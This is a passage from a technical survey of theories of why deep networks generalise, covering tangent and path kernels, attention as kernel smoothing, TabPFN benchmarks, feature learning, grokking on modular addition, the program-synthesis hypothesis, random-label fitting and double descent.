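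In this regime, the theory explains why gradient descent reaches zero training error and identifies which function training will produce among the many that fit the data. Both are otherwise very hard to work out. The limit is also non-parametric in every sense, since it has infinitely many dimensions and its formula contains every training example.

However, a fixed kernel loses some of the advantages of networks. With n training examples, the prediction is always a combination of the n functions K(x, xᵢ). These functions don't depend on the training outputs, so Barron's worst-case limit for functions chosen in advance applies, and the method, like any linear smoother, cannot be locally adaptive. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) notes that the best practical networks consistently outperform the kernels of their random starting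 weights, which suggests that real training leaves the fixed-kernel regime.

### Domingos's path kernel

The equation for df(x)/dt needs no assumption about width, and it remains true when the kernel changes. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up its effects over the whole of training. He defined the path kernel as the tangent kernel integrated over the training run,

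P(x, x′) = ∫ K_t(x, x′) dt,

and proved that, as the learning rate goes to zero,

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x)·P(x, xᵢ).

With squared loss, the coefficient is

aᵢ(x) = ∫ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ))·K_t(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt.

This is the average error on example i during training, weighted by the example's similarity to x at each moment. The short proof integrates the equation for df(x)/dt, then multiplies and divides each term by P(x, xᵢ). The theorem covers any model that is differentiable in its parameters, whatever its architecture.

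Domingos concludes that deep networks memorise their training data and match new inputs against it. The final weights equal the starting weights plus a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, so in his view the weights are the superimposed examples. On this view, a network is a memory-based learner whose storage does not grow with the data. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, since gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture already provides.

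The main objection is that a kernel machine's coefficients are constants, but here they depend on x, as does the starting function f₀. Suppose that training lasts one unit of time, and that the error on one training example is 1 during the first half and 0.1 during the second. One new input has a tangent kernel of 2 with this example in the first half and 0 in the second, and another new input has the reverse. Both inputs have a path kernel of 1 with the example, but the coefficient is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. The example's similarity to a new input therefore doesn't determine how much it influences the prediction.

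This form alone does not restrict the function. With one training example and a kernel that is never zero, we can write any function g this way by setting a₁(x) = (g(x) − b)/K(x, x₁). Domingos's formula is informative because the training run determines its coefficients, but its resemblance to a kernel machine adds little.

Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on x but says they still play much the same role as the example weights in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the network's time derivative is exactly a kernel machine at each moment, which is a weaker claim than that the trained network is one. If the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, it cancels out of the coefficients, which then no longer depend on x. The path-kernel formula then gives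 a true kernel machine (apart from f₀), in the regime that tangent-kernel theory already covered.

The path kernel also depends on the training outputs, because they help determine the path of the weights. An analyst normally chooses a kernel before seeing the outputs, or uses them to adjust a few settings such as the length scale. The path kernel is available only after training, and it may already contain much of what the network has learned. Domingos's doubts about representation learning therefore do not follow from his theorem. The gradients come from a fixed architecture, but training can change them so much that dissimilar inputs become similar.

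### Exact formulas and practical training

Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of data. Courtois and colleagues derive a version for finite steps, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. In their experiments, which used 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, this sum is 1, so the bound does not guarantee a small error.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the error. Within each training step, they follow the gradient at the new input continuously as the weights move in a straight line, but hold the training examples' gradients fixed, as gradient descent does. The network's output is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per step. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which they ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

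The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output stays constant during training. Bell and colleagues point out that this holds for classifiers trained with the usual loss, the negative log probability of the correct category, if the log probability itself is treated as the model's output. The slope is then always −1. However, the gradient of a training example's log probability shrinks as the network becomes confident about that example, so the kernel now contains the information about errors that used to be in the coefficients. The kernel also still depends on the training run.

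Guo and colleagues extend Domingos's formula to the training methods used in practice. The result of stochastic gradient descent depends on which examples are in each batch, so they describe the network's expected output over the random batches. They approximate the steps by a continuous random process and show that the expected output has the path-kernel form, with an error of the order of the learning rate. Momentum, which carries part of each step into later steps, gives past errors an exponentially decaying weight. RMSprop rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the kernel rescales the gradients in the same way. Adam combines the two methods, and the error in its formula is of the order of the square root of the learning rate. The theorems assume that the network is smooth in its parameters, which rules out ReLU units.

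They also examined how the tangent kernel changes during training. In one experiment, a network learned to tell points on a circle from points in a disk inside it. For several reference points, they found the 100 training points with the most similar gradients. During training, these came to be mostly from the reference point's own class, while the 100 closest points by ordinary distance were largely mixed. Small ReLU networks trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs behaved similarly. Gradient similarity had no clear relation to category at the start, but after training it was high within each category and close to zero between categories. When a network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients for 5 to 9 did not form separate clusters.

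These experiments support the idea that gradient similarity describes which inputs a trained network treats as similar. They also show that the kernel moves far from its initial value during training, which is evidence against the fixed-kernel theory for these networks.

Guo and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could separate the two classes using the trained network's gradients as inputs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Courtois and colleagues had already proved that if a network's last layer is linear, its output is a linear function of its gradients. So whenever such a network classifies every training point correctly, some linear function of the gradients does too.

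The formulas also do not settle whether a network can generalize beyond its training data. Domingos takes the failures of deep networks far from their training examples as a sign that they are kernel machines. Courtois and colleagues trained a network to fill in shapes from their outlines, and it failed on a shape much more complicated than those it had seen. But they also built a small convolutional network for a one-dimensional version of the task, in which the network had to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of 128 digits was odd or even. After training on strings with ten ones, it had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty. A slightly different architecture did not converge. The path-kernel formula covers the networks that failed as well as the one that succeeded, so it cannot explain the difference without further facts about the kernel.

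### Attention as kernel smoothing

Some networks do refer to stored examples when they predict. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can receive a list of solved examples as part of its input and then predict the output for a new case without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning. The transformer compares the new case with the examples through attention, which turns each item into a query q, a key k and a value v. For a given query, attention returns a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to

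exp(q·kᵢ/T),

where T, the temperature, is normally the square root of the length of the keys.

Statisticians have used a similar average since 1964. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts at x by averaging the training outputs, with weights proportional to a kernel of the distance between x and each training input. If queries and keys all have length 1, then |q − kᵢ|² = 2 − 2q·kᵢ, so the attention weights are also proportional to

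exp(−|q − kᵢ|²/2T).

This is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of √T, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) points out. (In practice, keys and queries need not have length 1, and then a long key can attract weight without being close to the query.)

Suppose three stored examples have outputs of 10, 20 and 30, and their keys have inner products of 1, 0.5 and 0 with the query. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the prediction is 16.8. At a temperature of 0.25, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the prediction is 11.5. Lowering the temperature is like using fewer neighbours in nearest-neighbour prediction, except that every example keeps some weight.

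*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) observes that the Nadaraya–Watson estimator measures distance between inputs alone, while attention learns its similarity measure using the outputs. This difference matters because it lets a transformer learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, which a fixed distance would count in full.

Attention can also do more than average the outputs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) shows that an attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent with a Gaussian kernel and a step size that depends on where the new case lies relative to the examples. A transformer with several layers might therefore improve on its first estimate.

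Other results concern what transformers can represent. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can compute the Nadaraya–Watson estimator exactly, and *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the weights for a kernel that falls to zero at a finite distance. Like the universal approximation theorems, these results show that suitable network parameters exist, but they are not evidence that trained transformers use them.

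A transformer is non-parametric with respect to the examples in its input, by the definitions that an ordinary network fails. It predicts from stored examples, and the storage it needs grows with their number. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (2026) treats this as a drawback, because nobody can store an arbitrarily long history. The alternative is to summarise the past in a fixed number of values that the model keeps updating, which makes attention parametric.

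### Prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained specifically to learn from examples in its input. Its designers write a program that generates artificial data sets, each from a different random relation between inputs and outputs. They hide some of the outputs, and the transformer learns to predict them from the remaining examples. After training on a very large number of these data sets, it can make predictions for a real data set without changing its weights.

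This procedure approximates Bayesian inference. If the loss is minus the log probability, its expected value is lowest when the network predicts the true probabilities of the hidden outputs given the visible rows. These are the Bayesian predictions for a prior that matches the data generator. Suppose the program draws a coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses the coin several times. After three heads in four tosses, the best prediction for the next toss is a two-thirds chance of heads, and a network that minimises the loss will learn to give this answer. The designers need a program that can sample from the prior, but they do not have to calculate a posterior. How well the network predicts on real data depends on how closely the artificial data resemble them.

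The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. The first version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 input columns. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, the latest version can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns, and has 220 million parameters.

For classification, the final step of TabPFN-3.5 is attention over the labels of the training rows, so a category's probability depends on how much attention its training rows receive. This is kernel smoothing with a learned similarity. But many earlier layers process the whole table to produce that similarity, so the similarity of two rows can change with the rest of the data. TabPFN is good evidence that predicting from stored examples can work well, but it doesn't support the claim that a fixed kernel is enough.

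Prior Labs reports the following results. The last column gives the share of comparisons that the best TabPFN-3.5 variant won against the strongest competitor trained separately on each data set. RealMLP is a fully connected network, and XGBoost and CatBoost each combine many decision trees.

| Benchmark | Kind of data | Rank of the best variant | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 51 standard tables | 1st of 89 | 96% against RealMLP |
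| BeyondArena | Includes large, grouped and time-ordered tables | 1st of 29 | 79% against RealMLP |
| STRABLE | 108 tables with text fields | 1st of 197 | 98% against XGBoost |
| TALENT | 300 tables | 1st of 37 | 91% against CatBoost |

These are the developer's own figures, and four of TabArena's seven authors also co-wrote the report on the previous version, *TabPFN-3* (2026). The variant that did best on the first three benchmarks does extra computation for each prediction, using a method that Prior Labs keeps secret. On TabArena, the standard version scored 130 Elo points above AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. On STRABLE, the company compared its models with published results, so newer competitors are missing.

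The results are weaker when the new rows differ systematically from the training rows or when there are very many rows. Some BeyondArena tests use rows from a group, such as a hospital or country, absent from the training data, and others use rows from a later period. Prior Labs acknowledges that combinations of fully connected networks, tuned and trained on each data set, still do best on these tests and on large tables. The time-ordered tables also tend to be large, so the effects of time and size are hard to separate. Among tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these competitors on both grouped and time-ordered data. For some of the grouped tables, Prior Labs gave TabPFN the group labels, which departs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

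## The view that networks learn their own features and algorithms

A fixed kernel defines how similar two inputs are without using the training outputs. According to a rival view, networks often outperform kernel machines because they learn during training which similarities matter. A feature is any quantity that a model computes from its inputs, such as the output of a hidden unit. Feature learning occurs when training changes how a network represents its inputs. Some researchers also argue that learned features can combine to form an algorithm that solves the task.

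A finite network has a limited number of basis functions, its hidden units, and training can reshape all of them. In the fixed-kernel limit there are infinitely many, but training changes only how much each one contributes. These fixed functions are hard to improve on when there is a single input, because there is already a kink close to wherever one is needed. But they cannot change direction to suit the target, so Barron's worst-case bound applies when there are hundreds of inputs.

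Infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks have the same limitation. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, points out that the kernel of such a network depends only on the network's settings, so the data cannot change its representation. In a finite network, random weights give a range of possible kernels, and the posterior can put more probability on those that suit the data. Aitchison found that this flexibility helps when the infinite network's assumptions don't match the problem.

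### When features move

Whether features move depends partly on the size of the starting weights. Consider a network with two inputs and linear units:

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

All four weights start at the same value, so the output starts at zero. The only training example is x = (2, 1) with y = 1, which many pairs of coefficients fit exactly. Gradient descent takes very small steps. The tangent kernel is 4(u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + 4(u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′, so training can change how much each input contributes to similarity.

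| Starting weights | Final coefficient of x₁ | Final coefficient of x₂ | Weight of x₁ relative to x₂ in the final kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 70 |

A fixed kernel would give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2. A network starting with large weights gives almost the same answer, because a tiny relative change in them is enough to fit the example. Small weights have to grow many times over, and those attached to the larger input grow faster, so the network ends up using almost only that input. This helps if the target depends on that input alone and hurts if both inputs matter.

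The learning rate also matters, because one that would make a fixed-kernel model diverge can move a network to a region where its kernel is different. An even smaller network, f = vw, with a target of 0 and a loss of ½f², shows how. Its tangent kernel is K = v² + w², and a step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηK + η²f². If v = 1.5, w = 0.1 and η = 1, then K is 2.26. With a fixed kernel, each step would multiply the error by −1.26, so it would grow in size forever. In the network, the error grows in size from 0.15 to 0.25 over four steps, but those steps also shrink the weights. By then K has fallen to 1.95, and the error starts to shrink.

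A general theory of features that change during training is much harder than the theory of a fixed kernel. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a closure problem. The change in the tangent kernel depends on the network's second derivatives, whose change depends on the third derivatives, and so on. Researchers usually study a special limit or a simplified model in which this chain ends. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the missing information statistically and use the noise in training to derive how the kernel tends to evolve. Their analysis assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of the noise from ordinary random batches.

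### How many examples a fixed kernel needs

Parity is a clear example of a target that a fixed kernel learns poorly. Suppose there are n inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is the product of k of them. Which k inputs matter is not known in advance. Any smaller group of the relevant inputs gives no information about the output.

After N examples, a fixed-kernel prediction combines N functions that do not depend on the outputs. The possible targets, one for each choice of k inputs, are uncorrelated, so the shares of their variance that N functions can explain add up to at most N. With C possible targets, the average share is at most N/C. A kernel that treats all inputs alike does equally well on every target on average, so it needs at least C/2 examples to explain half the variance of any of them.

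| Inputs, n | Relevant inputs, k | Possible targets | Examples a fixed kernel needs to explain half the variance, at least | Examples needed in principle, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4,950 | 2,475 | 13 |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 80,850 | 18 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 38 million | 27 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166 million | 83 million | 28 |

The last column is for a learner that checks every possible target against the data. Each example rules out about half of the wrong targets.

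A network can represent these targets with very few units. For k = 2, the product x₁x₂ equals

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1,

so the network needs only one hidden direction, x₁ + x₂. To see whether gradient descent can find it, take 1,001 inputs and a unit whose incoming weights all start at 1. If the network's output starts near zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ over the examples that activate the unit, counting the others as zero. For the two relevant inputs, this average is 0.0126. For the other 999 it is about a thousand times smaller. With 100,000 examples, the random error in each average is about 0.0022, so the relevant weights stand out clearly. A fixed kernel with the same data can explain at most 20% of the variance.

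One step is not enough, because the small errors in the other 999 weights together outweigh the signal, and further training has to remove them. The advantage also disappears quickly as k grows. With four relevant inputs out of 1,001, the size of the average for each relevant input falls to 0.0000126, and it would take about 100 billion examples to make it equally clear, compared with a lower limit of 21 billion for the kernel. Feature learning by gradient descent saves a lot of data only if the hidden structure produces a detectable signal in the gradients.

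### Finite networks against their own kernels

On real images, the outcome depends on the architecture. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, 2020) compared finite networks with the kernels of their infinitely wide versions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the finite networks with a small learning rate and no weight decay to keep them close to the kernel theory. One of the convolutional networks used pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image.

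| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Tangent kernel | Random-weight kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 81% | 85% | 77% | 78% |

The kernels beat a single network on the first two architectures. Lee and colleagues attribute the fully connected network's deficit mainly to variance from its random starting weights, since the deficit disappeared when they averaged 64 networks. The random-weight kernel, which corresponds to Neal's Bayesian limit, usually did at least as well as the tangent kernel. This is unexpected if one thinks of the random-weight kernel as a network with only its last layer trained.

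But by design, the experiment excluded the training methods that change features. Weight decay and large learning rates both make even wide networks behave differently from the kernel. For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay with early stopping raised accuracy from 61% to 76%, well above the accuracy of its kernels. With those methods and extra training images made by shifting and mirroring the originals, the finite networks reached 69%, 86% and 87%. The best corresponding kernels, also with extra images, reached 62%, 73% and 85%.

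Better preprocessing closed much of the gap for the kernels. Removing most of the correlation between pixels raised the accuracy of the pooled network's random-weight kernel from 78% to 83%. A hand-designed representation can therefore provide much of the network's advantage on this data set.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which should help a network recognise an object that has moved. In the infinitely wide limit without pooling, this weight sharing provably has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues found that when they shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower convolutional network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, so it seems to have benefited from weight sharing, which has no effect in the corresponding kernel.

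These experiments are good evidence that a fixed kernel misses something important in convolutional networks, but they do not show how large the difference is for modern systems. The networks had at most eight convolutional layers, and computing one exact kernel for a pooled network typically took about 1,200 GPU hours.

### Kernels with learned features

A kernel method can also learn features. In deep kernel learning, the Gaussian process's kernel is K(g(x), g(x′)), where g is a network. The analyst usually trains the network and the Gaussian process together by maximising the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood normally protects against overfitting, but it does so less well here because it averages over the Gaussian process's functions and not over the network's weights.

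A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one random function into another. If the inner function is nearly flat in one region and steep in another, the combined function varies slowly in the first region and quickly in the second. Functions drawn from an ordinary Gaussian process with one length scale tend to be equally rough everywhere. But the posterior of a deep Gaussian process no longer has a simple formula, so people have to approximate it.

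Recursive feature machines learn features without a network or gradient descent. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, describe a loop with these steps:

- Fit a kernel machine to the training data, measuring the squared distance between inputs as (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′). At first, M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
- Compute the gradient of the fitted function at every training input, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the results.
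- Replace M with the square root of this average, and fit again.

If the first fit has an average squared slope of 1 along one input and 0.04 along another, and the two slopes are uncorrelated, the new M gives the inputs weights of 1 and 0.2. The second input then counts a fifth as much as the first towards squared distance. If the target depends on a single hidden direction and the fit is good, all the gradients point along that direction, and the new kernel depends only on it.

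Earlier work proposed that networks do something similar. It found that in each layer, the weight matrix's transpose times the matrix itself is highly correlated with the average gradient product for that layer's inputs. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Nyström in which gradient descent with infinitely small steps does not by itself make these matrices compatible, so the correlation needs some further cause, perhaps the noise in ordinary training.

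Gaussian process networks learn each unit's activation function from the data. In *GNet* (Gu, 2026), each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as usual, and then applies a Gaussian process as its activation function. Training splits each batch in two, predicts one part from the other, and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error.

Gu avoids the usual heavy computation because each unit's activation function has only one input. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|) and the points in order, he can find the total contribution from all the points to the left of a given point by updating the previous point's total in a single operation. Multiplying the kernel matrix by a list of a million numbers then takes on the order of a million operations instead of a trillion, with no approximation. Gu proves that a fixed arrangement of such units can approximate any network of the same shape with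 conventional activation functions, and that ReLU networks of the corresponding shape cannot approximate everything that arrangement can represent. He also reports competitive accuracy on several regression problems, including one from physics with many inputs.

Hybrids such as recursive feature machines and Gaussian process networks make the distinction between networks and kernel methods less important. They are memory-based, because they predict from stored training examples, but they also learn their features from the outputs. The evidence against the fixed-kernel view therefore does little to rule out kernels whose similarity measure can change.

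### A network that learns modular addition

In at least one case, a transformer trained on modular addition, researchers have worked out in detail what a network's learned features compute. Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a late rise known as grokking.

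The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. It then combines the values for a and b using identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

which give the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

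over the frequencies. At the right answer every cosine is 1.

The network in their main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6. A single frequency would also put the right answer first, but only by 1 to 0.998. Using several frequencies makes the result much less sensitive to small errors.

The evidence comes from several kinds of measurement. The weights that represent the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which matter later in the network. The weights that turn the last hidden layer into scores match waves at these five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines, one at each of these frequencies. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and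 the replacement slightly lowered the loss on unseen pairs.

They then found that removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. This is stronger evidence than finding waves in the weights, because a pattern could be present without affecting the answers. The results were broadly similar for other depths, training fractions and prime moduli.

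Other networks can solve the task differently. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that models without attention can learn an algorithm that doesn't rely on these identities. Multiplication seemed for a while to need a more complicated method, because the weights contained every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had used the wrong frequencies. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, so one can multiply numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the weights look simple again and the network turns out to use the rotation method.

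### Why accuracy rises late

Nanda and colleagues tracked the rotation algorithm during training with two measures. The loss after removing every frequency except the key ones shows how well the algorithm works alone, and the loss after removing the key frequencies shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Both changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

They divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the rotation algorithm while the memorised answers are still in place. In the last phase, weight decay removes the memorised answers and accuracy jumps. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised solution adds noise that hides the general one until the two are about equally strong.

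Weight decay favours the rotation algorithm because it uses one set of weights for every pair, whereas memorising requires separate adjustments for thousands of pairs. In the networks studied, grokking did not occur without regularisation. Other researchers have argued that instabilities in training can have a similar effect, producing grokking without an explicit penalty on the weights.

Recursive feature machines also generalise late, which suggests that weight decay does not fully explain the delay. Mallinar and colleagues trained them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Each round solves the kernel equations exactly, so the training error is zero from the start and there is no weight decay to gradually erase memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. The loss on unseen pairs also barely changed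 in those early rounds, so the jump is not just a result of using accuracy, which counts each answer only as right or wrong.

The matrix M, however, changed steadily. For addition, the part of M that links the two numbers gradually took on a striped pattern, in which each entry depends only on the difference or the sum of the two numbers modulo 61. Ordinary kernel machines learned the task easily when Mallinar and colleagues gave them random features with this pattern. Networks trained on inputs transformed in the same way also learned much faster. Theoretical analysis suggests that a kernel machine with such features carries out the same rotation algorithm as the transformer. Late generalisation on this task therefore seems to depend on learning the right features, which both gradient descent and this very different procedure can do.

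### Training as program synthesis

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, generalises from cases like this to the hypothesis that deep learning works because training carries out a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple steps, each using only a few values. He says that others have suggested versions of this hypothesis.

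Furman's model for an ideal learner is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. No computer can carry it out, but he suggests that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by building programs up gradually instead of listing them.

The direct evidence for this view is the structure people have found inside trained networks. Besides modular addition, Furman points to image classifiers in which edge detectors feed into shape detectors, which feed into object detectors. He also argues that the hypothesis explains how networks escape the curse of dimensionality, since a program breaks a problem with many inputs into steps that each have few. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem on compositional targets supports part of this argument, but it assumes near-perfect training, and how training finds a good solution is what most needs explaining.

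Some readers replied that the claim has little content, because a network with its weights is already a program that a computer can run, and so is a polynomial or a lookup table. One reader with a doctorate from a program synthesis group described learning programs as a general kind of curve-fitting. Furman answers that polynomial regression and kernel methods search only a narrow family of functions chosen by a person, whereas networks can express almost any efficient program and still tend to find simple ones. Recursive feature machines complicate this answer, because they are kernel methods and appear to find the same algorithm for modular addition as a transformer.

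Another reader suggested replacing "short programs" with "simple functions". A complete lookup table for modular addition gives the same answers as the rotation algorithm, so it generalises equally well. Furman replies that training acts on the weights, and two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. He therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function. A large network can have a small effective program if, for example, many of its units never activate. The learning coefficient from singular learning theory might make the idea of an effective program precise, but he acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory definition yet. Without one, it is hard to say what a network that had failed to learn a program would look like.

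The comparison with Solomonoff induction also has known limits. Pseudorandom functions have short programs, so Solomonoff induction would learn them, but gradient descent presumably can't in a reasonable time, because that would break modern cryptography. Parity is also easy for an ideal Bayesian learner and hard for gradient descent. One commenter recalled an experiment in which networks had to combine the answers to several simple image questions by parity. Learning stopped at around four questions, but continued up to about 20 when the networks were also trained on the individual answers. Furman accepts that gradient descent must differ from the Bayesian ideal in cases like these.

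He also concedes that cases as clean as modular addition are rare. In his view, a messy network may contain a program that people don't yet know how to read, and the history of modular multiplication shows that this can happen. But the same argument would apply to any network that people failed to interpret, so no such failure could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be more convincing if someone could predict, before looking inside a network trained on a practical task, which algorithm it had learned.

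## The view that a preference for simple functions governs generalisation

Many functions fit any training set exactly. Program synthesis is one version of the broader idea that networks predict well because training tends to find a simple function among them. This idea became prominent after an experiment showed that networks that predict well can also fit pure noise.

### Networks that fit random labels

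Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on standard data sets such as CIFAR-10, then trained the same networks again with random labels. With the original labels, the networks made few errors on either the training images or new ones. With random labels, the networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. But they could not predict the labels of new images, because with ten categories any guess at a random label has only a one in ten chance of being right.

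CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so there are 10^50,000 ways to label them. A network that easily fits labels drawn at random can presumably fit almost all of them. This is a problem for the classical explanation of generalisation, which relies on the capacity of the model class, meaning how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary data. A common measure for two categories is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d and there are n training examples, the gap between training error and true error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

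√(d·log n / n)

for every model in the class at once. Straight lines that divide a plane have d = 3, so with 10,000 examples this expression is about 0.05. A class that can fit any labels on its n training points has d of at least n, which makes the expression larger than 1. Since an error rate can never exceed 1, the bound is then useless. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random labels on average, fails for the same reason.

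A bound that holds for every function the network can represent must also hold for functions that fit the training images but get nearly all other images wrong, so a sharper calculation would not help.

Ordinary training found weights that fit the random labels, so even the functions that training can reach, and not just those the network can represent, are too varied for a capacity bound to explain generalisation. Explicit regularisation does not explain it either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues switched off data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which disables random units during training), and the networks predicted only slightly worse on real labels. With these methods switched on, the networks could still fit random labels very well in most cases.

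### Double descent

Prediction can also improve as a model grows beyond the size at which it first fits the training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) measured error on new data as they increased the size of networks, decision trees and other models. The error fell, rose as the models approached an exact fit, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reproduces double descent with linear regression. Every input feature is a copy of the target plus independent noise. Suppose the target and the noise both have variance 1 and there are 100 training examples. With more than 100 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the method chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table gives the approximate squared error on new data.

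| Features | Error of the fitted model | Lowest possible error with these features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 0.011 |
| 98 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 150 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

With 98 features, the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise in the training set, which takes large weights. With 1,000 features, it can spread the signal over many small weights, and the noise in the features averages out. Part of the improvement comes from the extra information in the added features, which also reduces the lowest possible error, shown in the last column. But the fitted model's error falls relative to that minimum too, from about 100 times as large with 98 features to only 1.2 times with 1,000.

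Wilson explains the second descent through effective dimensionality, which applies the effective-parameter formula for Gaussian processes to the curvature of the loss. In both this linear model and a convolutional network trained on photographs, effective dimensionality rises with model size until the model can fit the data exactly and then falls, so larger models past that point are simpler by this measure. Wilson also points out that physicists had described double descent by 1989. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis by Curth and others in which the second descent disappears for several methods if one plots error against an effective number of parameters. That analysis did not cover deep networks.

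### A flexible model with a soft preference

Wilson argues that a learner can allow almost any function and still avoid overfitting, provided that it prefers some of the functions that fit the data to others. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard restriction such as allowing only straight lines.

His main example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. The loss adds a penalty to the misfit:

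2⁰w₀² + 2¹w₁² + 2²w₂² + … + 2¹⁵⁰w₁₅₀²,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of x to the power j. Higher powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only as far as the data require.

Suppose the data are three points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the polynomial has to pass through all of them. Any combination of odd powers whose coefficients add up to 1 does so. The penalty is smallest when x has a coefficient of 0.75, x³ has 0.19, x⁵ has 0.05 and so on, which gives a prediction of 0.40 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. If every power were penalised equally, all 75 odd powers would have equal coefficients and the prediction would be 0.009. Wilson writes that the model prefers the straight line, which is not quite right for this penalty because spreading the coefficient over several powers makes the penalty smaller. But the result is fairly close to a line, while an equal penalty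 gives a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply.

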